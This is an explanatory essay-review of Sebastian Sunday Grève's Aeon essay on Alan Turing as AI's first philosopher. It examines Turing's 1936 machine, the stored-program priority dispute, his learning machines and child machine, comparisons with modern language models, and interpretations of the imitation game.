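# Sebastian Sunday Grève's essay on Alan Turing as AI's first philosopher

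## The essay, its author and the computer that can rewrite its own program

*AI's first philosopher* is an essay on Alan Turing by the philosopher Sebastian Sunday Grève, published in the online magazine Aeon in April 2022. Turing (1912–1954) was the British mathematician who described an abstract computer in 1936, worked on breaking the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War, and proposed a well-known test for machine intelligence in 1950. Grève wants readers to remember him as a philosopher too. In the essay's opening, which PHI Learning's *AI's First Philosopher* reprints, he argues that because Turing died young and most of his work long remained classified or hard to obtain, it is no surprise if people still have lessons to learn from him, including about "the philosophical foundations of AI".

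This seems about half right as an explanation of the neglect. *The Impact of Alan Turing* also puts wartime secrecy first among the reasons Turing was little known to the public in his lifetime. But it adds that the 1936 paper would have looked abstruse to most scientists before computers were common, and that his later work on artificial intelligence had little practical effect even on his closest colleagues. The 1936 and 1950 papers were both published openly in journals, but readers lacked some of the material in between, such as a 1948 report on machine intelligence that Turing never published.

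Grève is German, received his doctorate from Oxford in 2018, joined Peking University in 2019 and has been a tenured associate professor there since 2026, according to Peking University's *Sebastian Sunday Grève*. Much of his work is on Ludwig Wittgenstein, and a growing part is on AI, including a 2025 journal paper, "Turing's Philosophy of AI", listed on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. Berggruen Institute's *Sebastian Sunday-Grève* mentions a book on Turing in progress for Cambridge University Press.

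The essay had a modest circulation. PHI Learning, an Indian publisher, dated its partial reprint 24 April 2022. RealClearBooks selected the essay the next day under the heading *We Should Remember Turing as a Philosopher* (2022), and the audio service Curio released a 29-minute recording on 1 May. No published reply is known. Miłkowski (2022) also wrote about Turing as a philosopher, in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, for a journal issue titled "Turing the Philosopher", but he submitted the paper in February, before the essay appeared.

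### The machine of 1936

Grève bases the first part of his case on the stored-program design, in which a computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so it can read and change both. He credits Turing with discovering this principle in 1936, twelve years before the first modern computer ran.

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), Turing set out to define exactly which numbers a person could work out, digit by digit, by following rules. He compared the person to a machine with a finite number of internal states. A tape divided into squares runs through the machine, which scans one square at a time. Each square is blank or holds one symbol. The current state and the scanned symbol determine what the machine does next. It may print a symbol, erase one, move one square left or right, and change its state. A finite table lists what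 to do in each case. The tape never runs out, but only finitely many squares hold symbols at any moment.

Here is the table of a machine that adds one stroke to a row of strokes. It starts in state q1 on the leftmost stroke.

| State | Scanned symbol | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | stroke | leave it, move right | q1 |
| q1 | blank | print a stroke, stay put | q2 |

No line begins with q2, so the machine stops when it reaches q2. Given two strokes, it moves right twice, prints a third stroke in the first empty square, and stops.

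Turing then turned such tables into text. In his code a state is the letter D followed by As (one A for q1, two for q2). A symbol is D followed by Cs, and a bare D is the blank. L, R and N stand for a move left, a move right and no move. Each instruction gives the state, the scanned symbol, the symbol to leave behind, the move and the next state, with a semicolon to close it. If the stroke is DC, the adding machine becomes:

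`DADCDCRDA;DADDCNDAA;`

Swap each character for a digit, as Turing also did, and the machine turns into a whole number, 31323253173133263117.

The universal Turing machine, as it was later called, is one fixed machine that can do the work of any other. Its tape begins with the other machine's string, followed by a running record of the other machine's tape, with the code for the current state just before the scanned symbol. For two strokes, the record starts as `DA DC DC` (the spaces are only for legibility). The universal machine searches the string for an instruction that begins with that state and symbol, finds that the first instruction matches, and writes the next snapshot, `DC DA DC`. The same instruction applies again and gives `DC DC DA D`, where the last D is the empty square. Now the second instruction matches and gives `DC DC DAA DC`, which represents three strokes and a state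 for which the string has no instruction. The instructions for adding strokes are all in the string, so the same universal machine does something else when a different string is at the front of the tape.

Grève stresses that the program, once on the tape, can be scanned, written and erased like anything else there. That's right, though the universal machine of 1936 only reads its string and never alters it. The design makes rewriting possible, and even a tiny edit can greatly change what a machine does. Deleting the last A from the string above, for example, stops the machine from ever reaching q2, so it prints a stroke, steps right and repeats this for ever.

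Turing preferred machines that never stop. He wanted them to print the infinite decimals of numbers such as π, and he called a machine "circular" if it printed only finitely many digits.

Almost no real numbers (numbers with endless decimal expansions) can be computed by a machine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains. Every machine has a description number, so one can list the machines in order of that number and list the numbers they compute in the same order. Georg Cantor had shown that no list contains all the real numbers. If one takes the first digit of the first number, the second digit of the second, and so on, and changes each of them, the result is a new number that differs from every number on the list. Grève writes that Turing's type of machine "could compute any real number", but he limits this to numbers that some rule-following machine of the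 same kind could compute, and with that limit the claim is correct.

The new number would be computable if a machine could produce it by changing the digits one after another. To do so, the machine would first have to separate the description numbers of machines that print digits for ever from those of machines that get stuck, and Turing proved that no general process can do this. He used this result to show that no method can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable. This answered the Entscheidungsproblem, which David Hilbert had posed.

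Later writers usually state a closely related problem, the halting problem: is there a program that can tell, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever stop? If there were, one could use it to build a second program that takes any program's description and checks whether that program would stop when given its own description. The second program then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. Given its own description, the second program would stop if and only if it didn't, which is a contradiction, so a program that solves the halting problem cannot exist.

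### What a machine can figure out for itself

Grève draws on the stored-program design for what he calls a deep insight into the limits of machine learning. He writes that a machine with this design can do nothing in principle that it "cannot in principle figure out for itself". This is the boldest claim in the early part of the essay, and whether it is true depends a good deal on what "figure out" means.

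An easy argument supports this claim. A program is a finite string over seven characters. A machine can write out all the strings of length one, then all those of length two, and so on, discarding any that aren't well formed, so it will eventually produce every possible program. Since the universal machine can run any program on its tape, it can start blank and gain any ability that a program could give it.

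But listing the right program among others doesn't identify it. Suppose the machine is searching for the program that adds one stroke, and has a few worked examples to test candidates against: two strokes should become three, and five should become six. It can't run each candidate to the end, because some never stop. Instead, it can run the first candidate for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on. Eventually some candidate will pass, but it may not be the right one. A program that adds a stroke to rows of up to five and erases longer rows would also pass, as would infinitely many others. Further examples would rule out some of these wrong programs, but others would always remain.

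The machine would have to show that a candidate gives the right answer for every possible row. Proving this is easy for a program this simple, but no method works for all programs, because such a method would also solve the halting problem.

Search works better when the machine can check each candidate solution with a procedure that always finishes. It can look for the factors of a large number by trying candidates and multiplying them, or for a proof in a formal system by generating texts and checking them line by line. If a solution exists, the machine will eventually reach it and be able to verify it.

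So Grève's claim is true in a modest form. The machine could come to write onto its tape any program that a person could write there, and no ability is available only through outside programming. He probably means this, since he says "in principle" twice. The more ambitious claim, that the machine can find the right program for any task and establish that it is right, is false. But human programmers have no general method for checking programs either, at least if people can't compute what no machine can, so the halting problem doesn't show that programming a machine from outside is better than letting it learn.

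The modest version would also achieve very little in practice. The program that adds one is twenty characters long, and there are about 80 quadrillion strings of that length. Going through them all at a billion strings a second would take around two and a half years.

Grève says that Turing saw the implication and its practical potential very early, and then quotes Max Newman, Turing's Cambridge teacher, who said that Turing was "even then interested in the possibility of actually constructing a machine". This is good evidence that Turing thought about building a universal machine, but not that he was thinking in 1936 about machines that find their own programs. That interest appears in his writings only in the 1940s.

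### Whose idea was the stored program?

Grève also writes that virtually all modern computers "are modelled on Turing's idea". Historians disagree about this, and their dispute is about whether the mathematician John von Neumann drew on Turing's idea when he wrote the "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC" in 1945. The report was a plan for a successor to ENIAC, the electronic computer that J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly had designed at the University of Pennsylvania. Operators programmed ENIAC by re-routing cables and setting switches, which could take three weeks. The EDVAC would store instructions as numbers in the same rewritable memory as the data. The report circulated widely and shaped the first generation of stored-program machines, the earliest of which ran in Manchester on 21 June 1948.

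Copeland and Sommaruga (2015), in *The Stored-Program Universal Computer*, think von Neumann took the fundamental conception from Turing's 1936 paper, which by their account he had read before the war. Their best witness is Julian Bigelow, von Neumann's chief engineer on a later computer at Princeton, who called Turing's machine "the germinal idea" and recalled that von Neumann gave his engineers the paper to read. HuffPost's *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing* cites another colleague, Stanley Frankel, who remembered von Neumann firmly saying that the fundamental conception was Turing's. These are recollections, Bigelow's from 1971 and 2002, and Copeland and Sommaruga concede that no diary entry or surviving letter from the time settles the matter.

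Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley answered in a January 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, drawing on a typescript of three lectures by von Neumann that Priestley had found. The two historians date it to the summer or autumn of 1945. In the third lecture, von Neumann explains the universal machine accurately and calls the idea "simple and neat". He also says that the analogy between a Turing machine and a real high-speed computer breaks down, because nobody can wait forever for an answer. He then gives more than twice as much space to networks of idealised neurons. The First Draft cites only a paper on such networks, not Turing's. Haigh and Priestley conclude that von Neumann understood Turing's paper very well but did not use it to design a computer. They add that groups at Harvard, Bell Labs and Pennsylvania had started computer projects without any knowledge of Turing's paper.

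The lectures show that von Neumann knew the paper in 1945, but they probably came after the First Draft, so they are weak evidence about what he had in mind while writing it. The missing citation is also weak evidence about his debts, because the First Draft went out under his name alone, without those of his collaborators Eckert and Mauchly, who were furious. Copeland and Sommaruga also point to a 1946 design paper for the Princeton computer, which refers to "formal-logical" work as proof that stored programs can in the abstract control any sequence of operations. Arthur Burks, one of its three authors, told Copeland that this meant Turing's work.

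Eckert's role weighs more heavily against a purely Turing-centred story. He had the idea of storing instructions as numbers in 1944, while working on a memory made of mercury-filled tubes, and Mauchly said the two of them were discussing it months before von Neumann's first visit. If they are right, one route to the stored program began with hardware and may have developed independently of the 1936 paper.

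Some historians think the question is badly put. Replying to Haigh and Priestley, Edgar Daylight agrees that, if the answer must be yes or no, von Neumann didn't learn how to design a computer from the universal machine. But he thinks the reality is more complex, partly because some knowledge, such as von Neumann's background in engineering, can't be put in writing. In *Less is more in the Fifties* (2017), he and his co-authors complain that people often treat the EDVAC design, the universal machine and the stored-program computer as a single concept. The phrase "stored-program computer" dates only from the 1950s.

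Turing's influence is easiest to trace in his own design. At the end of 1945, at the National Physical Laboratory near London, he finished a report that University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* describes as the first relatively complete specification of an electronic stored-program digital computer. By then he had studied the First Draft. John Womersley, who recruited him, had read the 1936 paper soon after it came out and had considered building a version of its machine from telephone relays. But Haigh notes in *Actually, Turing Didn't Invent the Computer* (2013) that few people in the 1940s understood what Turing's work had to do with actual machines.

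Logically, Grève is right to date the stored program to 1936, because Turing's universal machine stores its instructions on its tape, which is its memory. His statement that modern computers are modelled on Turing's idea is fair for the machine Turing himself designed, but unproven for the EDVAC, whose design most other computers followed.

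## Machines that learn and the child machine

A stored-program machine can change its own instructions, but something has to guide the changes for them to be improvements. Turing thought teaching could do this. He first said so in public on 20 February 1947, in a talk to the London Mathematical Society, held in his Cambridge archive as *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*. Most of the talk was about the ACE, the computer he was designing at the National Physical Laboratory. In *The Essential Turing*, Copeland (2004) calls the talk the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence.

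Near the end, Turing took up the complaint that computers can only carry out the processes people instruct them to. He agreed that people had so far used them only in this way, but he imagined a machine whose first programs could modify themselves when there was good reason. After a while the programs might have changed beyond recognition, and the machine might be getting the results its users wanted by a much more efficient method. Turing compared it to a pupil who had learnt from his master but "had added much more by his own work", and said he would feel obliged to call such a machine intelligent. Letting a machine alter its instructions provides a mechanism for learning from experience, he said, "but this of course does not get us very far".

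Turing also asked for "fair play" for machines. By his theorem of 1936, a machine that never makes a mistake in sorting provable formulas from unprovable ones must sometimes give no answer. Human mathematicians blunder when they try out new methods, and people forgive them. Turing wanted to allow machines occasional wrong answers too, because "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He is right that a theorem about infallible machines doesn't limit how well a fallible one might do, although permission to make mistakes doesn't give a machine any ability.

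### Unorganised machines

Turing spent the following academic year at Cambridge, studying whether a machine could learn by experience, and wrote up the results in summer 1948 in a report called "Intelligent Machinery". The report starts from the brain, where some nerve circuits have fixed jobs, such as controlling breathing or sneezing. But people on either side of the English Channel speak different languages because of their training, not because their brains developed differently. Turing guessed that much of an infant's cortex is an "unorganised machine", largely random in structure until training organises it.

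His simplest example is the A-type machine, a network of identical units that all update at each tick of a central clock. Each unit is in state 0 or 1 and has two inputs, which come from randomly chosen units. At each tick, a unit goes to 0 if both its inputs were 1 a moment earlier, and otherwise it goes to 1. Engineers call this operation NAND, for "not and".

For example, three units can be arranged in a ring so that each takes one input from itself and one from the next unit. Unit 1 takes input from units 1 and 2, unit 2 from units 2 and 3, and unit 3 from units 3 and 1.

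| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At the first tick, unit 1 reads two 1s and goes to 0, while the other two units each read a 0 and go to 1. The single 0 then travels round the ring forever. If the network starts with 1, 0, 0 instead, all three units go to 1 at the next tick, then to 0, and keep alternating. So the same wiring can behave differently depending on how it starts. A network of N units has only 2^N possible configurations (eight here), so left to itself it must eventually repeat.

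*Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks* (2011) states that A-type networks can represent any Boolean function, meaning any rule that turns a pattern of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. The units are therefore sufficient, but the right wiring is hard to find, and an A-type network cannot change its own wiring.

Turing's B-type machines overcome this with a small device on every connection. One NAND unit in the device combines the passing signal with a control signal stored by two other units. When the control signal is 1, the device swaps 0s and 1s, and when it is 0, the device always outputs 1. A constant 1 in effect cuts the connection, because the receiving NAND unit then responds only to its other input. An outside trainer can set the control signals to choose which connections have an effect. Turing called this "appropriate interference, mimicking education".

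Turing wrote that a B-type with enough units could do any required job, and could even become a universal machine with a limited memory. Copeland and Proudfoot point out in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* (1996) that this is false as it stands. No B-type can compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The device on each connection inverts the signal and the next unit inverts it again, so switching on a second input can never undo the effect of the first. Two devices in a row on each connection would fix the problem. More seriously, Turing had no procedure for working out which connections to cut.

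Turing did have a training method for his P-type machines, which aren't networks. A P-type machine is like one of his 1936 machines without its tape and with much of its table of instructions missing. When it reaches a gap, it fills it at random with a tentative 0 or 1. A "pain" signal from the teacher cancels all the tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them all permanent.

Turing worked through part of a run on paper, for a machine with five numbered situations. The machine performs act B in situation 3 and act A in situation 1. An entry of 0 for situation *s* sends it to the situation numbered by the remainder when 2*s* is divided by five, and an entry of 1 does the same with 2*s* + 1. The entry for situation 3 was 0, which sent the machine to situation 1, and the entry for situation 1 was 1, which sent it back to 3, so it kept repeating BABABA. Turing then applied a pain signal,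 which erased both entries. On the next pass the machine drew a 0 in situation 1 and left the loop by moving to situation 2.

The 2013 paper *Evolutionary Turing in the Context of Evolutionary Machines* classes the P-types as reinforcement learning, the modern name for training by reward and punishment. The general idea is right, but Turing's version is very crude. A pain signal erases good tentative entries along with bad ones, and a badly timed pleasure signal makes a mistake permanent. Copeland and Proudfoot report that Turing still managed, on paper, to organise a P-type into a universal machine after giving it an external memory.

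### The child machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, presented teaching as a practical answer to a problem of labour. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than a billion binary digits of storage to do well in the imitation game, his test by typed conversation. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day himself. So sixty people working for fifty years might do the job, if none of their work ended up in the wastepaper basket:

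60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 billion digits

That is 3,000 years of work for one person working every day. Writing everything out by hand would also require knowing what to write. Turing agrees elsewhere in the paper that nobody can list rules for what a person should do in every circumstance, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together. A teacher doesn't need such a list to correct a pupil.

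Turing therefore proposed to write a program for a child's mind and educate it. He hoped the child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that something like it would be easy to program. He assumed the education would take about as much work as a human child's. In his 1948 report he had estimated that a university graduate has had at least twenty years of contact with other people, far fewer than 3,000.

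Teaching a child machine saves work only if the experimenter finds a good one fairly quickly, and Turing didn't expect the first attempt to succeed. If each candidate needed twenty years of one teacher's time, 150 failures would take as much work as programming the adult by hand. He compared the search to evolution, with the child machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He expected the search to go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would help.

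Rewards and punishments are part of the education. The machine must be built so that a punishment makes it less likely to repeat what it did shortly before, and a reward makes it more likely to. Turing had tried this on one child machine, which Copeland and Proudfoot identify as a P-type. He taught it a few things, but by a method he thought "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a real success.

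Turing also saw that a teacher can convey little through rewards and punishments alone, because the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of them given. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. So Turing wanted "unemotional" channels as well. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to get the machine to obey orders in some language, and could then give most of the instruction in that language.

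Finally, he thought it probably wise to include a random element, since learning is a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. His example is the search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and count up, or pick numbers at random. Counting is faster here, reaching the only answer, 81, on the 31st try, while random picking would take about 150 tries on average. But Turing's argument is about problems with many solutions, and he thought learning was one of them. In such problems, a systematic search may first have to cross a huge region that contains no solutions.

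### Lovelace's objection

The best-known objection to these ideas came from Ada Lovelace, a century before the computers were built. She wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never finished, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Turing first replies, following the physicist Douglas Hartree, that Lovelace was describing the machine she knew, and that nothing she said rules out a machine that learns. The Analytical Engine was itself universal, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any learning machine that a digital computer can imitate.

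Turing then answers the claim that a machine can never take anyone by surprise by saying that machines surprise him all the time. He thinks people who deny this assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. This refutes the idea that programmers can foresee everything their programs will do. But surprise is a weak sign of originality, because a mistake in a program can surprise its author too.

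Turing's reply from learning is better. The teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what happens inside it, so it's odd to say that the machine does only what the teacher knows how to order it to do. In the 1948 report, he adds that teachers are pleased when a pupil makes a discovery, but don't claim credit for it unless they had told the pupil the result.

One can still object that the learning rules are themselves orders written by a person. Turing accepts that the basic rules never change and that learning alters only lesser, temporary ones, and he suggests a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. So a version of Lovelace's claim still holds, since everything the machine does follows from its original program, its training and its random draws. But the same may be true of people, whose heredity, upbringing and luck might account for everything they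 do. Turing asks who can be sure that their own original work wasn't "the growth of the seed planted" by teaching. This will not persuade someone who believes that people have a further power to originate things, and Turing has no proof that people lack it.

His answer also depends on how the machine is taught. In *Passed the Turing Test*, Bernardo Gonçalves (2024), a researcher at the University of São Paulo, quotes Turing's 1951 warning that one could easily arrange a machine's experiences so that they built it up into a form intended beforehand. Turing called this "a gross form of cheating", nearly as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. If the lessons only copy the teacher's answers into the machine, Lovelace's objection still holds.

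### Logic, neural networks and an unread report

According to Curio's summary of Grève's essay, Turing anticipated many critical ideas and techniques in both logic-based and connectionist AI. Logic-based programs use formal rules to draw conclusions from explicit statements. Connectionist programs are networks of simple neuron-like units that learn by changing their connections.

The logical half of the claim is well supported. The 1948 report describes intellectual activity as consisting "mainly of various kinds of search", an idea Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later popularised. The 1950 paper suggests that a child machine might have a complete system of logical inference built in. Its store would hold statements labelled as facts, conjectures, proved theorems or things an authority had said. If it held "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true", it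 could infer the order to do its homework, and it would be built to carry out any order it classed as well established. Turing also noticed that the rules of logic permit a very large number of moves at every step, and that choosing well among them makes a reasoner brilliant. But he had no working program of this kind and only sketched how the machine would choose.

Turing was ahead of his time in proposing to build computing machines from randomly connected units and then train them. Copeland knows of nobody who proposed this earlier. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described networks of idealised neurons in 1943, inspired partly by Turing's 1936 paper, but Copeland finds that they dealt with learning only in passing. *Toward Turing's A-type Unorganised Machines in an Unconventional Substrate* (2012) finds it surprising that Turing didn't cite them. He had probably come across their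 work in the First Draft on the EDVAC. Turing also proposed a method that researchers now use routinely. He would simulate both a network and its training on a computer, let it run, and then break in "as a kind of 'inspector of schools'" to check on progress.

Turing lacked the method that makes large networks learn. In modern gradient training, every connection has an adjustable strength, or weight. A program works out how the network's error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. A connection in a B-type machine is either on or off, so it can't be adjusted slightly. Even a trainer who knew that an answer was wrong would have no way to tell which of thousands of connections to switch.

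Others got further without Turing's help. In 1954 Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley at MIT, who didn't know of his report, ran the first computer simulations of neural networks. The networks had up to 128 units and adjustable weights, and were trained to recognise simple patterns. As far as Copeland and Proudfoot can tell, Frank Rosenblatt, whose "perceptron" of 1957 made such networks famous, didn't know of the report either. Donald Hebb's influential 1949 book on learning in the brain doesn't mention it.

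Turing anticipated connectionism, but there is no sign that he influenced the people who founded it. Sir Charles Darwin, who directed the National Physical Laboratory, called Turing's report on A-type and B-type networks a "schoolboy's essay" and unsuitable for publication. It was first published in 1968, fourteen years after Turing's death, and attracted little discussion. Readers could learn about child machines from the 1950 paper, but it doesn't cover A-type or B-type networks.

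### Child machines and language models

A 2023 essay in The New York Review of Books nevertheless says that ChatGPT "descends from Turing's protocol". Because so few people had read the report, it would be safer to say only that the two are alike in some ways. A language model begins as a network with random weights and a fairly simple design. In pretraining it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Its developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. Nobody writes its knowledge in by hand, and its developers know rather little about what goes on inside it, as Turing expected would be true of a learning machine's teacher.

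Reinforcement learning became more important in 2025. That January the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. The rewards depended mainly on whether the final answer was right. The model's score on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. This result is much more impressive than anything Turing achieved with rewards in his P-type machine, and it makes the comparison with a child machine more convincing than it was when ChatGPT first appeared.

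But R1-Zero had already learned from a vast amount of text when the rewards began, so it was not a blank notebook. This earlier training allowed it to learn from a right-or-wrong reward, which carries at most one bit of information per attempt, the limit Turing illustrated with "Casabianca". Turing proposed the reverse order, in which rewards and punishments come first and teach the machine to understand a language.

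Gonçalves thinks today's models prove Turing's concept, because their intelligence grows through learning rather than preprogramming, and he considers them able to pass the imitation game. But he argues that Turing had different machines in mind, modelled on the low-energy cortex of a human child and growing up much as children do. Current models learn inefficiently, and he considers the computing power they consume unsustainable. He seems right about efficiency, since no child needs to read many lifetimes' worth of text. His point about energy is a weaker guide to what Turing wanted. He supports it partly with a remark Turing made as a schoolboy in 1925 about making things with the least waste of energy, whereas the 1950 paper sets no limit on how much power a child machine may use.

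Gonçalves also links the sudden appearance of some skills in larger models to Turing's comparison of minds with atomic piles. A neutron that enters a pile causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below a critical size and keeps growing if it is above that size. Turing used this to ask whether one idea could set off a train of further ideas in a machine. That is different from a model gaining a skill, such as addition, once it is large enough.

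The New York Review essay compares the character of Turing's imagined machine with that of ChatGPT, which was given the same questions. Turing's machine takes thirty seconds over a sum and gets it wrong, and it declines to write a sonnet because it "never could write poetry". ChatGPT added instantly and correctly, wrote a bad poem, and gave a wrong answer to an easy chess problem. The essay finds an individual person in Turing's dialogues and only a hollow, generic voice in ChatGPT's replies. This is a fair description of a chatbot in 2023, but Turing wrote his machine's lines himself, so the essay compares a human author's invention with a program's real output. Much of the eager, generic manner also comes from later training, in which developers reward a model for being a helpful assistant, and they could have rewarded different behaviour, such as declining to write sonnets.

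A bigger difference is that a child machine would go on learning from its teachers and its own experience after training. A language model can use what is in the current conversation, but in ordinary use its weights don't change after its developers release it.

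## The imitation game and the case for calling Turing a philosopher

Anyone who educates a machine needs a way to tell whether it has learnt to think, and Turing proposed the imitation game. The game is also the hardest case for Grève's account of how Turing did philosophy. In the PhilPeople abstract of his 2025 paper "Turing's Philosophy of AI", Grève writes that Turing typically introduced "a conceptual device rooted in common sense" to define precisely a basic term such as "intelligence", "computer" or "learning".

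The account suits "computer" well, because Turing used an everyday idea to prepare the way for a definition. In 1936 he started with a person calculating with pencil and paper and ended with an exact class of machines. In 1950 he again started with a human computer, who follows a book of rules and has unlimited paper. But he warned that using this picture as a definition would risk circularity, so he described a digital computer by its parts: a store, a unit that carries out operations, and a control that makes the machine follow its instructions in the right order.

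Turing declined to take the last step with "thinking". If the word's meaning lay in its common use, he wrote, a Gallup poll could settle whether machines can think, which he called absurd. He offered to replace the question with another "instead of attempting such a definition". Grève's formula, taken literally, is therefore wrong about thinking. Whether a looser version is right depends on what Turing wanted the imitation game to do.

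### Three versions of the game

Turing first described the game in his 1948 report, in a passage that Proudfoot (2020) quotes at length in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*. The game involves three men, A, B and C. A and C are rather poor chess players, and B operates a "paper machine", working out a chess program's moves by hand. C sits in another room and plays against either A or the paper machine, without knowing which. Turing wrote that C "may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing", and added that he had done a less tidy version of the experiment.

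In 1950 Turing replaced chess with conversation. He began with a game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is the man by sending them typed questions. A tries to cause a mistake and B tries to prevent one. If the interrogator asks about hair, A might claim that his is shingled, with strands about nine inches long. Turing then put a machine in A's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. The standard is therefore the man's success rate. If men fool the interrogator in 30 games out of 100, a machine must do so in about 30 to match them.

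Some commentators infer that the machine has to pass as a woman. Copeland thinks this unlikely, because later in the paper Turing gives B's part to a man, and in 1952 he said the machine should pretend to be a man. Turing's sample questions also have nothing to do with sex. The interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move.

The last version comes from a BBC radio discussion between Turing, Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, broadcast on 14 and 23 January 1952, according to Turing Digital Archive's *AMT/B/6*. Turing and Braithwaite (1952), *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, replaces the single interrogator with a jury whose members must not be experts on machines. Each jury judges many times and sometimes faces a real man, so it can't do well by answering "machine" every time. The machine passes if it convinces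 a considerable proportion of the jury that it is human. It may use "all sorts of tricks", and the jurors may ask it anything, as IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* recounts.

In Turing's 1952 version of the game, the jury faces one contestant at a time, as the chess player did in 1948. In the 1950 version, the interrogator compares two contestants, which is probably harder for the machine.

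Turing's forecasts also differ. In 1950 he expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. In 1952 Newman asked about a machine that would stand a chance with "no questions barred", and Turing said this would take at least a hundred years. The two forecasts are compatible because a machine could fulfil the first even if interrogators caught it in seven games out of ten, and it could still do badly in a long and searching conversation.

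### What was the game for?

Many readers have taken the game as a behaviourist definition, on which thinking is the ability to converse like a person. Wolfe Mays, Turing's colleague at Manchester, called the criterion behaviourist in 1952, and the biographer Andrew Hodges calls it an operational definition. The best evidence for these readings is an exchange in the broadcast, in which Turing agreed when Newman said that, as he understood the test, nobody may "go behind the scenes and criticise the method" by which a machine reaches its answers.

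But in the same broadcast Turing said "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". He suggested calling the machines that pass "Grade A", to avoid begging the question of whether they think. Copeland shows that the 1950 paper rules out the definition too. Turing allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and such a machine would lose the game. So success in the game may be sufficient for thinking, but it isn't necessary, and a definition must give conditions that are both.

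In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised a famous objection to the test. A machine could in principle pass by looking up every reply in an enormous table of possible conversations, and few people would call that thinking. Copeland answers that the example refutes a definition, which has to hold in every possible world, but not a test meant for the actual one. In the actual world, the table would be too large to build. An interrogator who types only a hundred characters, choosing among 26 letters and a space, can produce 27^100 different messages, or about 10^143, while the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms.

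Another problem for behaviourists, Proudfoot notes, is that the game measures the interrogator's response. Her own reading starts from the heading of the 1948 passage, "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Turing wrote there that whether people regard something as intelligent depends on their own "state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself. One person may see intelligence in a machine, while another, who has found out the rules of its behaviour, does not. Proudfoot compares intelligence to colour. On some theories, an object is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal light. On her reading, Turing similarly holds that a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game.

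Her reading explains why there is an interrogator and why experts may not fill that role. It is less convincing as an account of what Turing thought intelligence *is*. His 1948 remark is about when people regard something as intelligent, and people can be mistaken about that. The interrogator also has to decide which contestant is human, and that judgment can differ from a judgment about which one seems intelligent. Turing said a machine would need to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid being identified.

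Miłkowski reads the game as conceptual engineering, which means improving a concept rather than describing how people already use it. His best evidence is the Gallup passage, in which Turing refuses to settle the question by common usage. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century usage would have changed enough that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". On this view the game is an "intuition pump", Daniel Dennett's term for a story that draws out a judgment. A reader who can imagine a machine conversing competently has admitted that machine intelligence is conceivable, even if nobody runs the test.

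Gonçalves also treats the game as a thought experiment, and the 1950 paper offers good evidence for this reading. Turing considered the suggestion of trying the game at once on existing computers, with several interrogators and proper statistics, and replied that his question was whether "there are imaginable computers which would do well". A July 2026 conference abstract, *Alan Turing's Rhetoric of "Experiment" and the Status of the Turing Test*, dates the use of the test as a practical experiment to the 1990s and the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots. But Turing had tried the chess version, and he called the 1950 game a criterion, so he may well have wanted a thought experiment that someone could one day carry out.

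The behaviourist reading would suit Grève's formula best, because it draws a precise definition from a parlour game, but Turing's own words count against it. Miłkowski's reading is the next closest. He finds that Turing's procedure resembles a "precising definition", which makes the meaning of an ordinary word more exact, though he thinks Turing's final aim was a computational theory of thinking. Proudfoot's reading is still rooted in common sense, through the average interrogator, but yields only a sufficient condition. Gonçalves's reading is compatible with Grève's "device" and needs no definition. If Grève means that Turing used familiar situations to make vague questions precise enough to argue about, he is right about the imitation game.

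### Feelings and living things

Jefferson attacked the idea of a thinking machine in a June 1949 lecture called "No mind for mechanical man". He would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. He said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fuse.

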